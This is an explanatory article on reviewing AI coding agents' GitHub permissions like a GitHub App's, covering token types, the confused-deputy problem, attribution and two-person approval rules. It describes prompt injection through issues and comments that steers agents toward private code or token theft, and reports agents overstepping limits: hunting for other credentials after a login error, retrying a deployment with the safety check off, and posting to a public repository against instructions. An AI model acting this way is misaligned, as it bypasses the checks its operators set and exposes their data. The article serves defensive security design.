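# AI coding agents as principals in threat models: reviewing their permissions as one reviews a GitHub App

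## Principals, permissions and how GitHub grants access to software

An AI coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read a repository, execute commands and propose or make changes. A repository holds a software project's files and their history, and GitHub is a service where organisations keep repositories, discuss bugs and review changes. An agent that works there needs its own rights or borrows someone else's, so a security team has to decide what the agent may do and on whose authority. Computer security has had a vocabulary for such decisions since the 1970s, and GitHub has a procedure for them, in which an administrator reviews a GitHub App before installing it. A GitHub App is a software integration with its own identity, a declared list of permissions and a chosen set of repositories. The review was designed for conventional software, and it is the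 starting point for reviewing agents.

### Four terms from computer security

A principal is a person, service or agent to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If a company gives its build server its own account, an administrator can let that account read only one repository, and the log records each read under the server's name. If the server instead logs in with an engineer's password, it has all her permissions, and the log records its reads under her name. The same paper's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of access, so reading a file and writing to it are separate permissions.

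Least privilege is the rule that a principal holds only the permissions its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) credits Saltzer and Schroeder with formalising it. A program that checks the spelling of documentation only needs to read files and post comments, so its administrator doesn't give it permission to change code. The program then can't change the code even if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. To apply the rule, someone has to know the job in advance, which is easy for a spelling checker and harder for a program that takes its assignments in plain English.

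A threat model describes what a team wants to protect, who might attack it and with what abilities, and which parts of the system the team assumes to be sound. For the spelling checker, the team wants to protect the code, the attacker is anyone who can submit a document, and the team assumes that GitHub enforces its permissions correctly. In Noyan's threat model for AI agents in companies, an attacker has compromised the agent, or the agent pursues aims its operators did not intend. In either case, the agent acts within the permissions it already holds. Noyan trusts three components: the orchestrator that runs the agent, the service that issues credentials, and a classifier that predicts from a task's description which permissions the task needs. He considers trust in the classifier the strongest of these assumptions, because an attacker may be able to influence the description.

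A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and so should be checked. The comment box on a public repository lies on such a boundary because anybody with an account can type there. A program that treats certain comments as commands therefore has to check who wrote them first. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary for agents by analogy with an operating system. It treats the language model as the user, an untrusted actor, and the agent's runtime (the ordinary program around the model) as the kernel, which decides what the user's requests may access.

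### What a coding agent does in one run

Pirch and colleagues study general-purpose assistants that run on a user's own machine. They exclude coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled. But coding agents also follow the loop they describe, and a small repair shows how it works on GitHub.

A user opens an issue, which is a bug report or request attached to a repository, to report that a date field shows the wrong month. A maintainer assigns the issue to the agent, which triggers the run. The runtime assembles a first prompt from the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the text of the issue. The model outputs a request to use a tool, perhaps to search the code for the date field. The runtime executes the search and appends the result to a list of messages, and the model reads the updated list and chooses its next step. It might open a file,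 change a line, run the tests, read an error and change the line again.

The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches its maximum number of steps. The agent then saves its changes on a branch, a separate line of work within the repository, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into another, usually the main one. People can read the proposal, run tests on it, and accept or reject it. The model itself produces only text. The runtime and its tools search, edit and publish using whatever credentials they can access, so reviewing the agent's permissions largely means reviewing those credentials.

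Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its operator. This is possible because the message list combines the operator's instructions, the issue, the project's files and the output of commands in the same input. All four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted data this way. They argue that security guidance in the standing instructions is a weak remedy because only the model applies it and later text can override it. Permissions that the runtime or GitHub enforces do not depend on how the model interprets the text.

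### The credentials that software can hold

A program usually shows GitHub which principal it is by presenting a token, a secret string used in place of a password. A token is similar to what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a capability, an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof of authorisation when presented. Both work for whoever holds them, so a token's scope and lifetime limit what a thief could do with it. The table gives the scope and lifetime of each type of credential, following GitHub's documentation as it stood between May and September 2026. A machine account is a user account, not a token, but teams use it for the same purpose.

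| Credential | Acts as | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal access token (classic) | The user who created it | Broad scopes, across every repository the user can reach | Expiry optional; GitHub removes tokens after a year without use |
| Personal access token (fine-grained) | The user who created it | One owner's resources, chosen repositories, individual permissions | Chosen at creation; may be unlimited unless a policy forbids it |
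| Machine account | Itself, as an ordinary user | The roles that people give it, and the limits of its tokens | Until someone closes it; its tokens follow the rules above |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | The GitHub Actions app | The repository that contains the workflow | One job, up to 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 on the organisation's own |
| Installation token | The GitHub App | The app's permissions and repositories, or a subset | 1 hour |
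| User access token | A user, through a GitHub App | What both the app and the user may do | 8 hours by default, renewable |

Personal access tokens are the easiest credentials to obtain, and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends the fine-grained type whenever possible. An organisation's owners can require approval for each fine-grained token, which can read only public resources until they approve it. GitHub still offers classic tokens because fine-grained ones have gaps. For example, an outside collaborator, who works on an organisation's repository without being a member, can access it only with a classic token. Neither type gives its owner extra rights, and both stop working on a resource when the owner loses access to it. An automation that depends on one engineer's token therefore fails when she leaves the company, and until then GitHub attributes its actions to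 her. GitHub intends these tokens for people acting on their own behalf and recommends GitHub Apps for long-lived integrations.

The lifetimes of fine-grained personal access tokens depend partly on policy. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) announced that tokens for personal projects could last indefinitely, while organisations and enterprises had a limit of 366 days by default. Where a limit applies, GitHub also rejects calls from existing tokens whose lifetime exceeds it. That default dates from October 2024, so an administrator should check the limit in the organisation's own settings.

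A machine account is a GitHub user account that a team opens for a program. The program gets its own name in the logs, and the team can give the account roles and tokens, as it would for a colleague's account. Those roles last until someone removes them. If several engineers share the password, the account becomes what Saltzer and Schroeder called a protection group, a principal that several individuals may use. Readers of the logs can then no longer tell from the account's entries which person was responsible.

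GITHUB_TOKEN belongs to GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows, which are automated tasks such as builds, tests or releases triggered by an event. GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job and ends it with the job. The token is a kind of installation token, because GitHub installs an app on the repository when somebody enables Actions and issues the token through that app. On GitHub's machines the token lasts at most 6 hours, because that is the longest a job may run there. On an organisation's own machines a job may run for five days, but GitHub stops renewing the token after 24 hours.

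The workflow's author can limit GITHUB_TOKEN's access with a `permissions` entry, for the whole workflow or for a single job. In an example from GitHub, a job that opens an issue receives `contents: read` and `issues: write`. This matters because workflows often include actions, reusable steps that outsiders may have written. An action can obtain the token even if the workflow doesn't pass it as an input.

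To get an installation token, a GitHub App signs a short statement of its identity with a private key and exchanges that statement for a token to one installation, meaning the app's presence on one account or organisation. By default, the token has all of the installation's access, but the app can request one limited to some of its permissions and up to 500 named repositories. No token can have more access than the installation. Each token expires after an hour, which limits what someone can do with a stolen one, but a thief with the private key could keep requesting new tokens until the app's owner replaced the key.

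The same app can also act for a person, using a user access token. Once the person signs in and authorises the app, GitHub attributes the app's activity to that person and allows only actions that both the person and the app have permission to take. The access token expires after eight hours, and the app can renew it with the refresh token issued alongside it, which is valid for six months. The app's owner can turn expiry off, although GitHub strongly encourages leaving it on. The user can withdraw the authorisation at any time, and GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* confirms that the tokens issued under it then stop working.

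### Installing a GitHub App

An organisation has to decide who can install apps before anyone reviews one. According to GitHub, a repository administrator can by default install an app on that repository without asking the organisation's owners, as long as the app does not request organisation-wide permissions or permission to administer repositories. Owners can restrict all installations to themselves. If a member who is not allowed to install an app tries to, GitHub emails the request to the organisation's owner. If a company keeps the default, a repository administrator may install an app with write access to code before anyone reviews it.

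The person who installs the app sees the permissions it requests and chooses which repositories it can access. GitHub advises installers to review those permissions and make sure they trust the app's owner. Installers cannot reject individual permissions. If an app requests too much access, they can limit it to a few repositories, ask its owner for a version that requests less, or decline to install it.

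Permissions fall into groups for repositories, organisations and personal accounts, and most have a read level and a write level, which includes read. Fine-grained personal access tokens use the same permission names. `contents` covers the files and their history, `issues` and `pull_requests` cover the discussions, and `secrets` covers the passwords and keys that a repository's workflows use. `workflows`, which exists only at the write level, lets its holder change the files that define automated jobs.

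An app that keeps a project's software libraries up to date needs write access to `contents`, to save new version numbers on a branch, and to `pull_requests`, to propose the changes. It needs `workflows` only if it also updates the actions that the project's workflows call. GitHub's token template for updating code and opening pull requests includes write access to all three, with a note advising users to remove `workflows` if they do not need it. An administrator who accepted the template's list without reading the note would let an app that only updates libraries alter the project's automated jobs too.

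If an app's owner later requests more permissions, GitHub asks the account that installed the app to review them, and the app keeps its old permissions until someone there approves. The owner can change the app's code without this approval. An app that has write access to `contents` to update version numbers could start rewriting other files with the same permission, which is why GitHub advises reviewing the app's owner as well as the permissions it requests.

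## How a coding agent differs from a human contributor and from a script

An administrator who checks the owner of a GitHub App learns who decides what the app's code does. A coding agent has an owner too, but its behaviour also depends on a language model and on whatever text the model reads during a run. Anyone who can open an issue can supply some of that text. Security teams have threat models for human contributors and for conventional automation, such as build scripts and bots that update a project's libraries. An agent does a contributor's work but can run unattended like a script, so neither threat model fits it without changes.

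### The three principals compared

| Question | Human contributor | Conventional automation | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change its behaviour? | The person, and anyone who persuades or deceives them | Whoever can edit its code, settings or dependencies | The same people as for automation, the model's maker, and anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Does its source predict its actions? | There is no source to read | Largely, if the inputs are known | Only the range of possible actions |
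| How fast and how much? | Working hours set a limit | Fast, in amounts that follow from the code | Fast, in amounts that depend on the model's choices and any cap |
| Can it answer for its actions? | Yes | No; its maintainer does | No; a person has to |
| What does past good conduct prove? | Something about skill and intentions | That the same version will probably treat similar inputs the same way | Little about new text, longer tasks or a new model |

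An attacker can change what a library bot does only by altering its code, its settings or something it depends on, and few people have permission to do that. A person can be persuaded or deceived, but she can usually tell a stranger's bug report from her manager's instruction. Language models do not make this distinction reliably. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database separately from the command. A model's message list has no such separation, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

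*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outsider with no access to an agent can influence it through a code comment or an issue. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI system in plain language. The survey also covers attackers who control a tool the agent uses and attackers who tamper with the model or its training data. A maintainer would not find any of these attacks by reading every line of the agent's own program.

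A reviewer can work out what the agent could do from the tools the program lets the model request, but not which steps it will take, because the model chooses each one during the run. BSA, a software industry group, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that agents' non-deterministic behaviour makes them hard to control with rules, and that their switching between tools makes fixed policies hard to enforce, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This difficulty applies mainly to rules meant to allow only the steps a task needs. A rule that forbids an operation altogether, such as deleting a repository, works whatever steps led the model to request it.

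A person would need hours to comment on every open issue in a large project. A script could do it in minutes, but a reviewer would find the loop in its source beforehand. An agent can work as fast as a script with no such loop in its program for a reviewer to find. How much of this work a person sees depends on how the team runs the agent. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy by what the agent may do without permission, and note that one product can operate at several levels. One team may have a developer approve each set of changes, while another may run the same agent unattended in the cloud and look only at the finished pull request. By then, a mistake may have reached shared systems.

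Saltzer and Schroeder's "unit of accountability" fits an agent only in the narrow sense that a log can record actions under the agent's name, because the agent cannot answer for those actions. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to sign off their patches to certify the origin of the code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation forbids agents to add this sign-off because only humans can legally give this certification, and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability for patches as non-negotiable.

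Accountability also deters people, who know that someone may check their work and that they could lose their access or their job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving agents a limited budget for extra permissions. Earlier schemes like this for employees relied partly on the fear that overspending would attract an audit. According to the paper, "an agent has no fear of audit", so the system itself has to enforce the budget.

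A clean record is weaker evidence for an agent than for a person or a script. It covers only the text the agent has read so far, and the next issue may contain a prompt injection unlike any before it. The model may also change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work alone for long periods, that behaved during limited internal use in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. It later replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and warned that a replay might not produce the same action, partly because of randomness, so a successful rerun is also limited evidence.

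### GitHub's assumptions about agents

In March 2026, GitHub published a threat model for GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* names two properties that change the threat model for automation. First, agents reason about the state of a repository and act on their own. This makes them useful, but it also means that a team cannot trust them by default, especially when they read untrusted material. Second, GitHub Actions is a permissive place to run them because everything in a job shares one trust domain, so each component can by default reach the same files, credentials and network.

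Sharing a trust domain suits conventional automation. A build script and a test tool can easily pass files and settings to each other, and both do what they were written to do. But an agent added to the same domain can read credentials intended for another component. This access depends on the agent's environment rather than the model, so a team can change it without waiting for better models. GitHub did so by putting the agent in an isolated container.

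Because of these properties, GitHub works on the assumption that the agent will try to see and change things that are off limits, send data by unintended routes, and misuse the channels it needs. An agent with command-line access could search configuration files and logs for credentials, then send them to a website or hide them in a public issue or comment, a channel it needs for its job. Even without access to secrets, it could flood a repository with pointless issues and pull requests until the maintainers could not keep up.

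GitHub's design assumes that agents will attempt forbidden actions, so engineers can prepare for them. GitHub gives no figures for how often agents do this, and the design doesn't depend on them. A reviewer who makes the same assumption can ask what would happen if a particular agent attempted each forbidden action, without having to judge whether it seems trustworthy.

An earlier GitHub post begins from risks to users. Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, lists three classes of risk for GitHub's hosted agents, and for Copilot coding agent in particular:

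- Data exfiltration: an agent with internet access sends repository data, or a token that can write to the repository, to an unintended destination.
- Impersonation and wrong attribution: nobody can tell which permissions the agent should have, or under whose direction it acted.
- Prompt injection: someone hides directives in material that the agent reads, and a maintainer starts the agent without knowing about them.

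Data exfiltration and prompt injection fit easily into the March 2026 model, but attribution raises a further question. Zhade asks who issued the directive when one person files an issue and another assigns it to Copilot. The question hardly arises with a library bot, because its instructions are in its code, and a manager can ask a human contributor why she made a change. But an agent may act on the words of the person who filed the issue with the authority of the person who assigned it, and a log that records only the agent's name would identify neither.

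### Harm with and without an attacker

An agent can cause harm even when nobody is attacking it, although prompt injection gets most of the attention in this field. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks through hostile data and backdoored models from the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten security. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent may take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, make an honest mistake, be redirected by injected text, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last of these in practice.

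A permission review only needs to distinguish between steering by an outsider, the agent's own errors, and actions beyond the agent's scope. An outsider can steer the agent through text it reads, a tool it uses, or the model itself. The agent then serves the outsider's purpose, and the person who started it may not notice.

An agent errs when it pursues the right purpose but gets a fact or a piece of code wrong. It may believe that a database is only for testing when other teams depend on it. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Agents also introduce errors into the software they write. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, more than 90% of which had at least one vulnerability.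 This figure needs a comparison with code that people write unaided. The survey also cites an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group but believed it was more secure, while a study of C programming found a smaller effect.

An agent exceeds its scope when it understands the purpose but takes a step that nobody authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. In another, an agent retried a deployment with the safety check switched off. Both steps could look like ordinary problem-solving, which makes such behaviour hard to catch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model in internal use had been told to post its results only to Slack, but had also opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository, following that project's guidelines.

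Jha and colleagues put manipulated and unreliable agents into one class of adversary, the "compromised agent". This is reasonable for setting permissions, since both kinds of agent act with the same credentials. Anthropic likewise argues that the defence is to block the dangerous action, whatever caused it. The cause does matter when a team chooses its other defences. A filter that looks for injected text cannot prevent an error or an unauthorised shortcut, because there is no hostile text to find. A team that thinks only about attackers might also give an agent broad permissions in a private repository where it trusts every contributor, but the agent could still delete the wrong branch.

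### What kind of principal is an agent?

Researchers and companies disagree about how an agent should fit into a permission system. Some want it to be its own principal, others see it as an extension of the user who started it, and others treat it as untrusted code that should hold no authority. A small example shows how these views differ. An engineer asks an agent to summarise the open issues in a public repository and post the summary there as a new issue. One of those issues, written by a stranger, contains a prompt injection aimed at the company's private code.

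Many companies that sell identity and security services support separate identities for agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of comments to NIST, lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those who want each agent to have its own verifiable credentials and limited permissions. In the example, the agent could be permitted only to read and write issues in the one public repository. The injection then could not reach private code, and GitHub's records would show the agent's name instead of the engineer's.

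The result changes if the company gives all its teams one agent with permission to read every private repository. The engineer could then ask it to include related issues from a repository that she is not allowed to open. An agent that complied would be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this failure using R, the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. The failure occurs when the agent accesses a target for a user because (agent, target) is in R, even though (user, target) is not. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) favours separate identities but guards against this failure. An agent may act only under a user's delegation, and the system checks every action against both the agent's identity and the authority it received.

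If the agent is an extension of the engineer, it has no rights beyond hers, and the confused deputy problem described in the previous paragraph cannot arise. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) defends this view using the law of agency. A delegate who exercises someone's entitlement does not claim a new one, so a service that admits a user should normally admit her authenticated agent, just as it should accept her choice of browser. Zhade similarly requires GitHub's hosted agents to always operate under the permissions of the user who initiated the interaction.

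The weakness here is that the engineer's rights are far wider than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues examine a nearly identical case, in which an agent reaches GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. If the user logs in with a classic personal access token that covers repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository she can access. To summarise the issues, it needs only two read-only tools in one repository. The injection could make the agent use the rest of this access to reach the private code, and the paper cites a report of an attack that did this. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes the general problem as a form of the confused deputy, in which an agent exercises its user's authority for another party's purpose. The comparison with a browser fails here because a browser does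 not normally choose its user's next step from a stranger's text.

A defender of the extension model could reply that the engineer should delegate only part of her authority. Parkinson and colleagues agree that a token that could only read the one repository would have prevented the attack. They add that her next task, fixing a failed build, requires permission to write code, so she would have to change the grant for each task or make it too broad again.

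The third position gives the agent no credentials. In GitHub's design for Agentic Workflows, the agent reads through a restricted channel and proposes changes, which separate components check and apply. In the example, the agent would write the summary and another job would post it. The injection might still spoil the summary, but the agent would have no token to steal. David C recommends a related rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, the summary would still be possible, because a stranger can read a public repository's issues and open a new one. Repairing the date field in the previous section would be harder. If a stranger had reported the fault, the agent could not save a branch in the repository and would have to work on a copy, as outside contributors do.

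An agent without credentials still has some influence, because another component posts what it writes. If the agent could also read private repositories, it might put their contents into the public summary. *DelegateGuard* proves that permissions alone cannot prevent this, because a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes through cannot stop a leak to a destination that is authorised and visible to outsiders. A person or a program also has to examine the text.

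The three positions conflict less than they first appear to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority the agent receives. A team can give an agent its own name in the logs, restrict it to what both it and its user may do, and still design the surrounding system as if the model were hostile. GitHub's hosted agent, Copilot, combines parts of all three. As Zhade describes it, Copilot opens pull requests under its own identity, names the initiating user as a co-author of the commits, and cannot commit directly to the default branch.

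People still disagree about whether a system may refuse an agent something that its user is allowed to do. For websites, the argument that users should be free to delegate has some force. The case for refusal is stronger for an organisation's own repositories, because an agent using an engineer's rights also brings in text written by other people. GitHub's user access tokens already limit conventional apps in this way, since an app can be denied something that its user is allowed to do.

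### Which older assumptions survive

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for AI Agents* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among NIST's commenters that cybersecurity fundamentals remain relevant to agents but need adapting. The most important part of the threat model for scripts that still applies to agents is that the platform enforces permissions whatever the program attempts. Several commenters in the Technology Policy Institute's digest, including CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, want at least one such deterministic layer outside the model.

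Least privilege also applies to agents, and neglecting it is more dangerous with an agent than with a script. Teams have rarely achieved it even for scripts. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. If a script's code never deletes anything, an unneeded permission to delete goes unused unless an attacker takes over the job. An agent may use that permission after reading one hostile comment, or on its own initiative. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study in which 6 of 11 agents chose an overprivileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less powerful one would have been enough.

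With a coding agent, unlike a script, reviewers also cannot tell what the program will do by reading its source, and they should not trust all components that run in the same job equally.

Two practices from the threat model for human contributors also apply to agents. Reviewing a change before merging it works regardless of who or what wrote the code, and named authorship works if a person is accountable for the agent's changes. The threat model's assumptions about motive and pace do not carry over, because an agent has no job to lose and may produce changes faster than people can read them. Projects often give a contributor wider access after a year of good patches, since the patches are some evidence of her judgement. A year of good patches from an agent supports only letting it continue the same tasks with the same permissions. The team has to review those permissions again if the maker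 replaces the model or the team connects the agent to a new source of text.

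## Whose authority the agent acts on, and who may approve its work

Before reviewing an agent's permissions, a team has to find out whose permissions they are. Parkinson and colleagues distinguish authority that a user delegates to an agent from authority that an organisation issues to the agent's own identity. GitHub offers both, and several arrangements in between. The choice determines whose name GitHub records beside the agent's actions and what else stops working when the team revokes the agent's access.

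| Source of the agent's authority | Name in GitHub's records | What revoking it also interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's session or personal access token | The developer | Her other tools that use the same login or token |
| A shared machine account | The machine account | Every program that uses the account |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | The GitHub Actions app | The rest of the job; disabling the workflow stops its other jobs too |
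| An installation token | The app | The app's work for everyone, if an administrator suspends or removes it |
| A user access token | The user, through the app | The app's work for that user |
| A managed identity of its own | The agent | Nothing beyond that agent's tasks |

The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use a developer's login. She installs it on her laptop, and it runs commands through her existing GitHub session. If it deletes a branch, GitHub's record looks the same as if she had done it herself, and an investigator needs the laptop's logs to tell the difference. A personal access token made only for the agent is slightly better, because she can revoke it without signing out everywhere else, but GitHub still records the agent's actions under her name.

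If three agents share a machine account, the team can't stop one without stopping the others, and it can't tell from the log which of them acted. GITHUB_TOKEN also makes actions hard to attribute, since every workflow in the repository acts as the same GitHub Actions app. An investigator has to find the workflow run behind an action to learn which agent ran and what started it. Revocation is easier because the token expires when the job ends.

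A managed identity is an identity that the organisation issues to a single agent and administers centrally. A team can get much the same result on GitHub by registering a separate app for each agent. Zhade reports that GitHub revokes the token for its own hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, at the end of each session.

In June 2026, GitHub introduced agent apps, which are agents that partner companies build and organisations install as GitHub Apps from GitHub's marketplace (GitHub, 2026). After installation, someone must also enable the app's agent features before the agent can run. If the organisation belongs to an enterprise, an enterprise administrator must allow agent apps as well. According to GitHub, each person authorises the agent to act on their behalf the first time they use it. The partner chooses the agent's prompt, model and tools, and can connect it to the partner's own systems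 through MCP servers. An administrator who reads only the list of GitHub permissions would miss those connections.

GitHub has also extended what apps can do without a signed-in user. Its *Copilot code review* announcement page from autumn 2026 lists a public preview of server-to-server authentication, which lets apps installed on an organisation make requests to Copilot. It also lists the general release of apps installed on an enterprise, which can replace classic personal access tokens in more of the enterprise's automation. Both changes make it easier to stop running agents on employees' credentials, and make it more important to know what happens when an app acts without any user's rights.

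### The intersection rule and the confused deputy

A user access token allows an action if and only if the app has the required permission, the organisation has installed the app on the repository, and the user could take the action herself. An installation token involves no user, so it allows every operation covered by the app's permissions on every repository where the app is installed.

Suppose a company has two private repositories, `website` and `billing`. It installs a coding app on `website` only, with permission to read and write `contents`. Ana can write to both repositories. Ben can write to `billing` but only read `website`.

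| Who asks, and about which repository | The person's own access | With a user access token | With an installation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, `website` | Write | Write | Write |
| Ana, `billing` | Write | None | None |
| Ben, `website` | Read | Read | Write |
| Ben, `billing` | Write | None | None |

Neither token gives access to `billing`, although both people can write there, because the company never installed the app on it. The app can't change the settings of `website` either, even if Ana is an administrator there, because it has no permission to administer repositories. The two tokens give different results only when Ben asks for a change to `website`. GitHub rejects the write with a user access token because Ben doesn't have write access, but allows it with an installation token because it checks only the app's permissions.

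Ben could use this by opening an issue in `website` that asks the agent to change how the shop calculates discounts. The agent edits the code and saves a branch that Ben could not have saved himself, which makes the app a confused deputy. Ben may mean no harm and may not know that his role is read-only. GitHub has enforced its rules correctly, and its log shows an app acting within its permissions.

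*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the parties to an agent's action in a hierarchy: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and the tool or service that carries it out. In a well-formed system, each party can pass on no more authority than it received. GitHub received a write request with a valid app credential, but the request exceeded this limit because Ben, the person behind it, had authority only to read.

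The app's developers can prevent this in their own code. Before each task, the app can look up Ben's role and either refuse the request or ask for an installation token limited to reading. This works as long as the check covers every way of starting the agent. If the developers later let people start it from a chat program and forget the check there, GitHub won't catch the mistake. If the app uses a user access token instead, GitHub checks Ben's permissions itself. Copilot cloud agent avoids the problem by accepting tasks only from people who can write to the repository.

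A user access token is therefore usually the better choice for a task that a person starts and waits for. An agent that runs every night has no user whose rights could limit it, so it needs an installation token or GITHUB_TOKEN. The team should limit that token to one repository and the permissions the job needs, and should assume that anyone who can start the agent can make it do anything the token allows. Personal tokens and shared machine accounts offer few advantages for either kind of task, except where an older system accepts nothing else.

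The intersection rule does not stop prompt injection, because a stranger's comment could still steer the agent into doing anything that both Ana and the app are allowed to do.

### Attribution in Copilot cloud agent

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an agent to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. Copilot cloud agent does most for traceability.

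According to GitHub, when a developer assigns an issue to the agent, each commit names the developer as co-author alongside Copilot and links to the agent's session log. A reviewer can therefore trace a suspicious line of code to the steps that led to it. Administrators can also read the session logs and the related events in the audit log.

The author name on a commit is weak evidence by itself, because it is just text that a program supplies. Copilot therefore signs its commits cryptographically, and GitHub marks them as verified. A valid signature shows that the agent made the commit and nobody has altered it since. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced the change in April. Until then, the agent could not work in repositories that require signed commits.

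The signature can't show whose idea the change was. If a customer files an issue and Ana assigns it to Copilot, Ana is listed as the co-author, and the customer's name appears only in the issue. Ana is a reasonable answer to Zhade's question about who issued the directive, since she decided to start the work and had the rights to do so. But after an incident, investigators have to read the issue and the session log as well as the commit, because the harmful instruction may have come from someone else's text.

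Attribution is less direct for automations, which start the agent on a schedule or when an event occurs. GitHub attributes their pull requests and code to the person who created the automation. Suppose Ana sets one up in March to investigate failed tests, and it opens a pull request in August while she is on holiday. Investigators can see from her name who is responsible for the automation, but she may not know that it ran. Teams that rely on automations need to give each one a current owner.

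GitHub has also started to credit requesters outside the commit history. Release notes used to credit only Copilot for a merged pull request from the agent. Since June 2026, they have also credited the developer who asked for it (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). GitHub presents this as recognition for developers, but it also helps readers find a person to ask about a change.

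### One person, one agent and the two-person rule

Many organisations require a second person to approve a change before it reaches the main branch. The rule protects against a careless employee, a dishonest one, and an attacker who has taken over one employee's account. To support it, GitHub lets a repository require a minimum number of approvals and doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests.

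An agent with its own identity can defeat this rule. Suppose Ana asks the agent for a change, and it opens a pull request under its own name. Since Ana is not the author, she could approve the pull request and merge it. GitHub would count an author and an approver, but only one person would have been involved. If Ana controls a machine account, she could also write the change herself and have the agent approve it from that account.

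If the agent had used Ana's personal token, GitHub would have recorded her as the pull request's author and blocked her from approving it. Giving the agent its own name makes the log more accurate, but the approval rule then has to check who asked for the work.

Ana can approve a pull request that she asked Copilot cloud agent to create, but her approval doesn't count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The same applies to the creator of an automation. GitHub describes the rule in terms of the person who asked for the pull request, so it is less clear whether Ana's approval counts if Ben opens the pull request and she asks Copilot to add code to it. A team with a strict two-person rule should test this case.

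Several other limits keep the agent's work separate until a person has looked at it. The agent can push to only one branch, either a new one created for the task or the branch of the pull request where someone mentioned the agent. It opens pull requests as drafts and can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them. The repository's branch protections and required checks also apply to the agent.

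GitHub also holds back workflows on the agent's pull requests until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run. A workflow may execute the proposed code to build or test it, using credentials that the agent never had. Without the pause, harmful code could run before anyone had read it. The pause also interrupts chains in which one automation opens a pull request that would start another.

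Administrators can relax some of these limits, and the repository's own rules determine how much others achieve:

- A setting lets workflows run automatically on Copilot's pull requests. This saves reviewers a click for each run, but the agent's code then executes before anyone has read it.
- If the repository doesn't require approvals, the rule against counting Ana's approval has no effect. She can take the draft out of draft status and merge it alone.
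- Administrators can let Copilot's separate code review feature submit approvals that count toward the required number.

The last and newest setting lets Copilot approve pull requests, so an approval no longer always means that a person approved the change. GitHub introduced it as a public preview in September (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). It is off by default. Enterprises and organisations can forbid it or leave the decision to the level below, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready, but that opinion doesn't count as an approval.

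A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot cloud agent, so one Copilot product can review another's work. GitHub's announcement of approvals doesn't specify whether they count on the cloud agent's own pull requests. If they do, and the repository requires one approval, Ana could ask for a change, let Copilot write and approve it, and merge it herself. An administrator should check this before turning on Copilot approvals, or limit them to paths such as documentation, where a bad change would do little harm.

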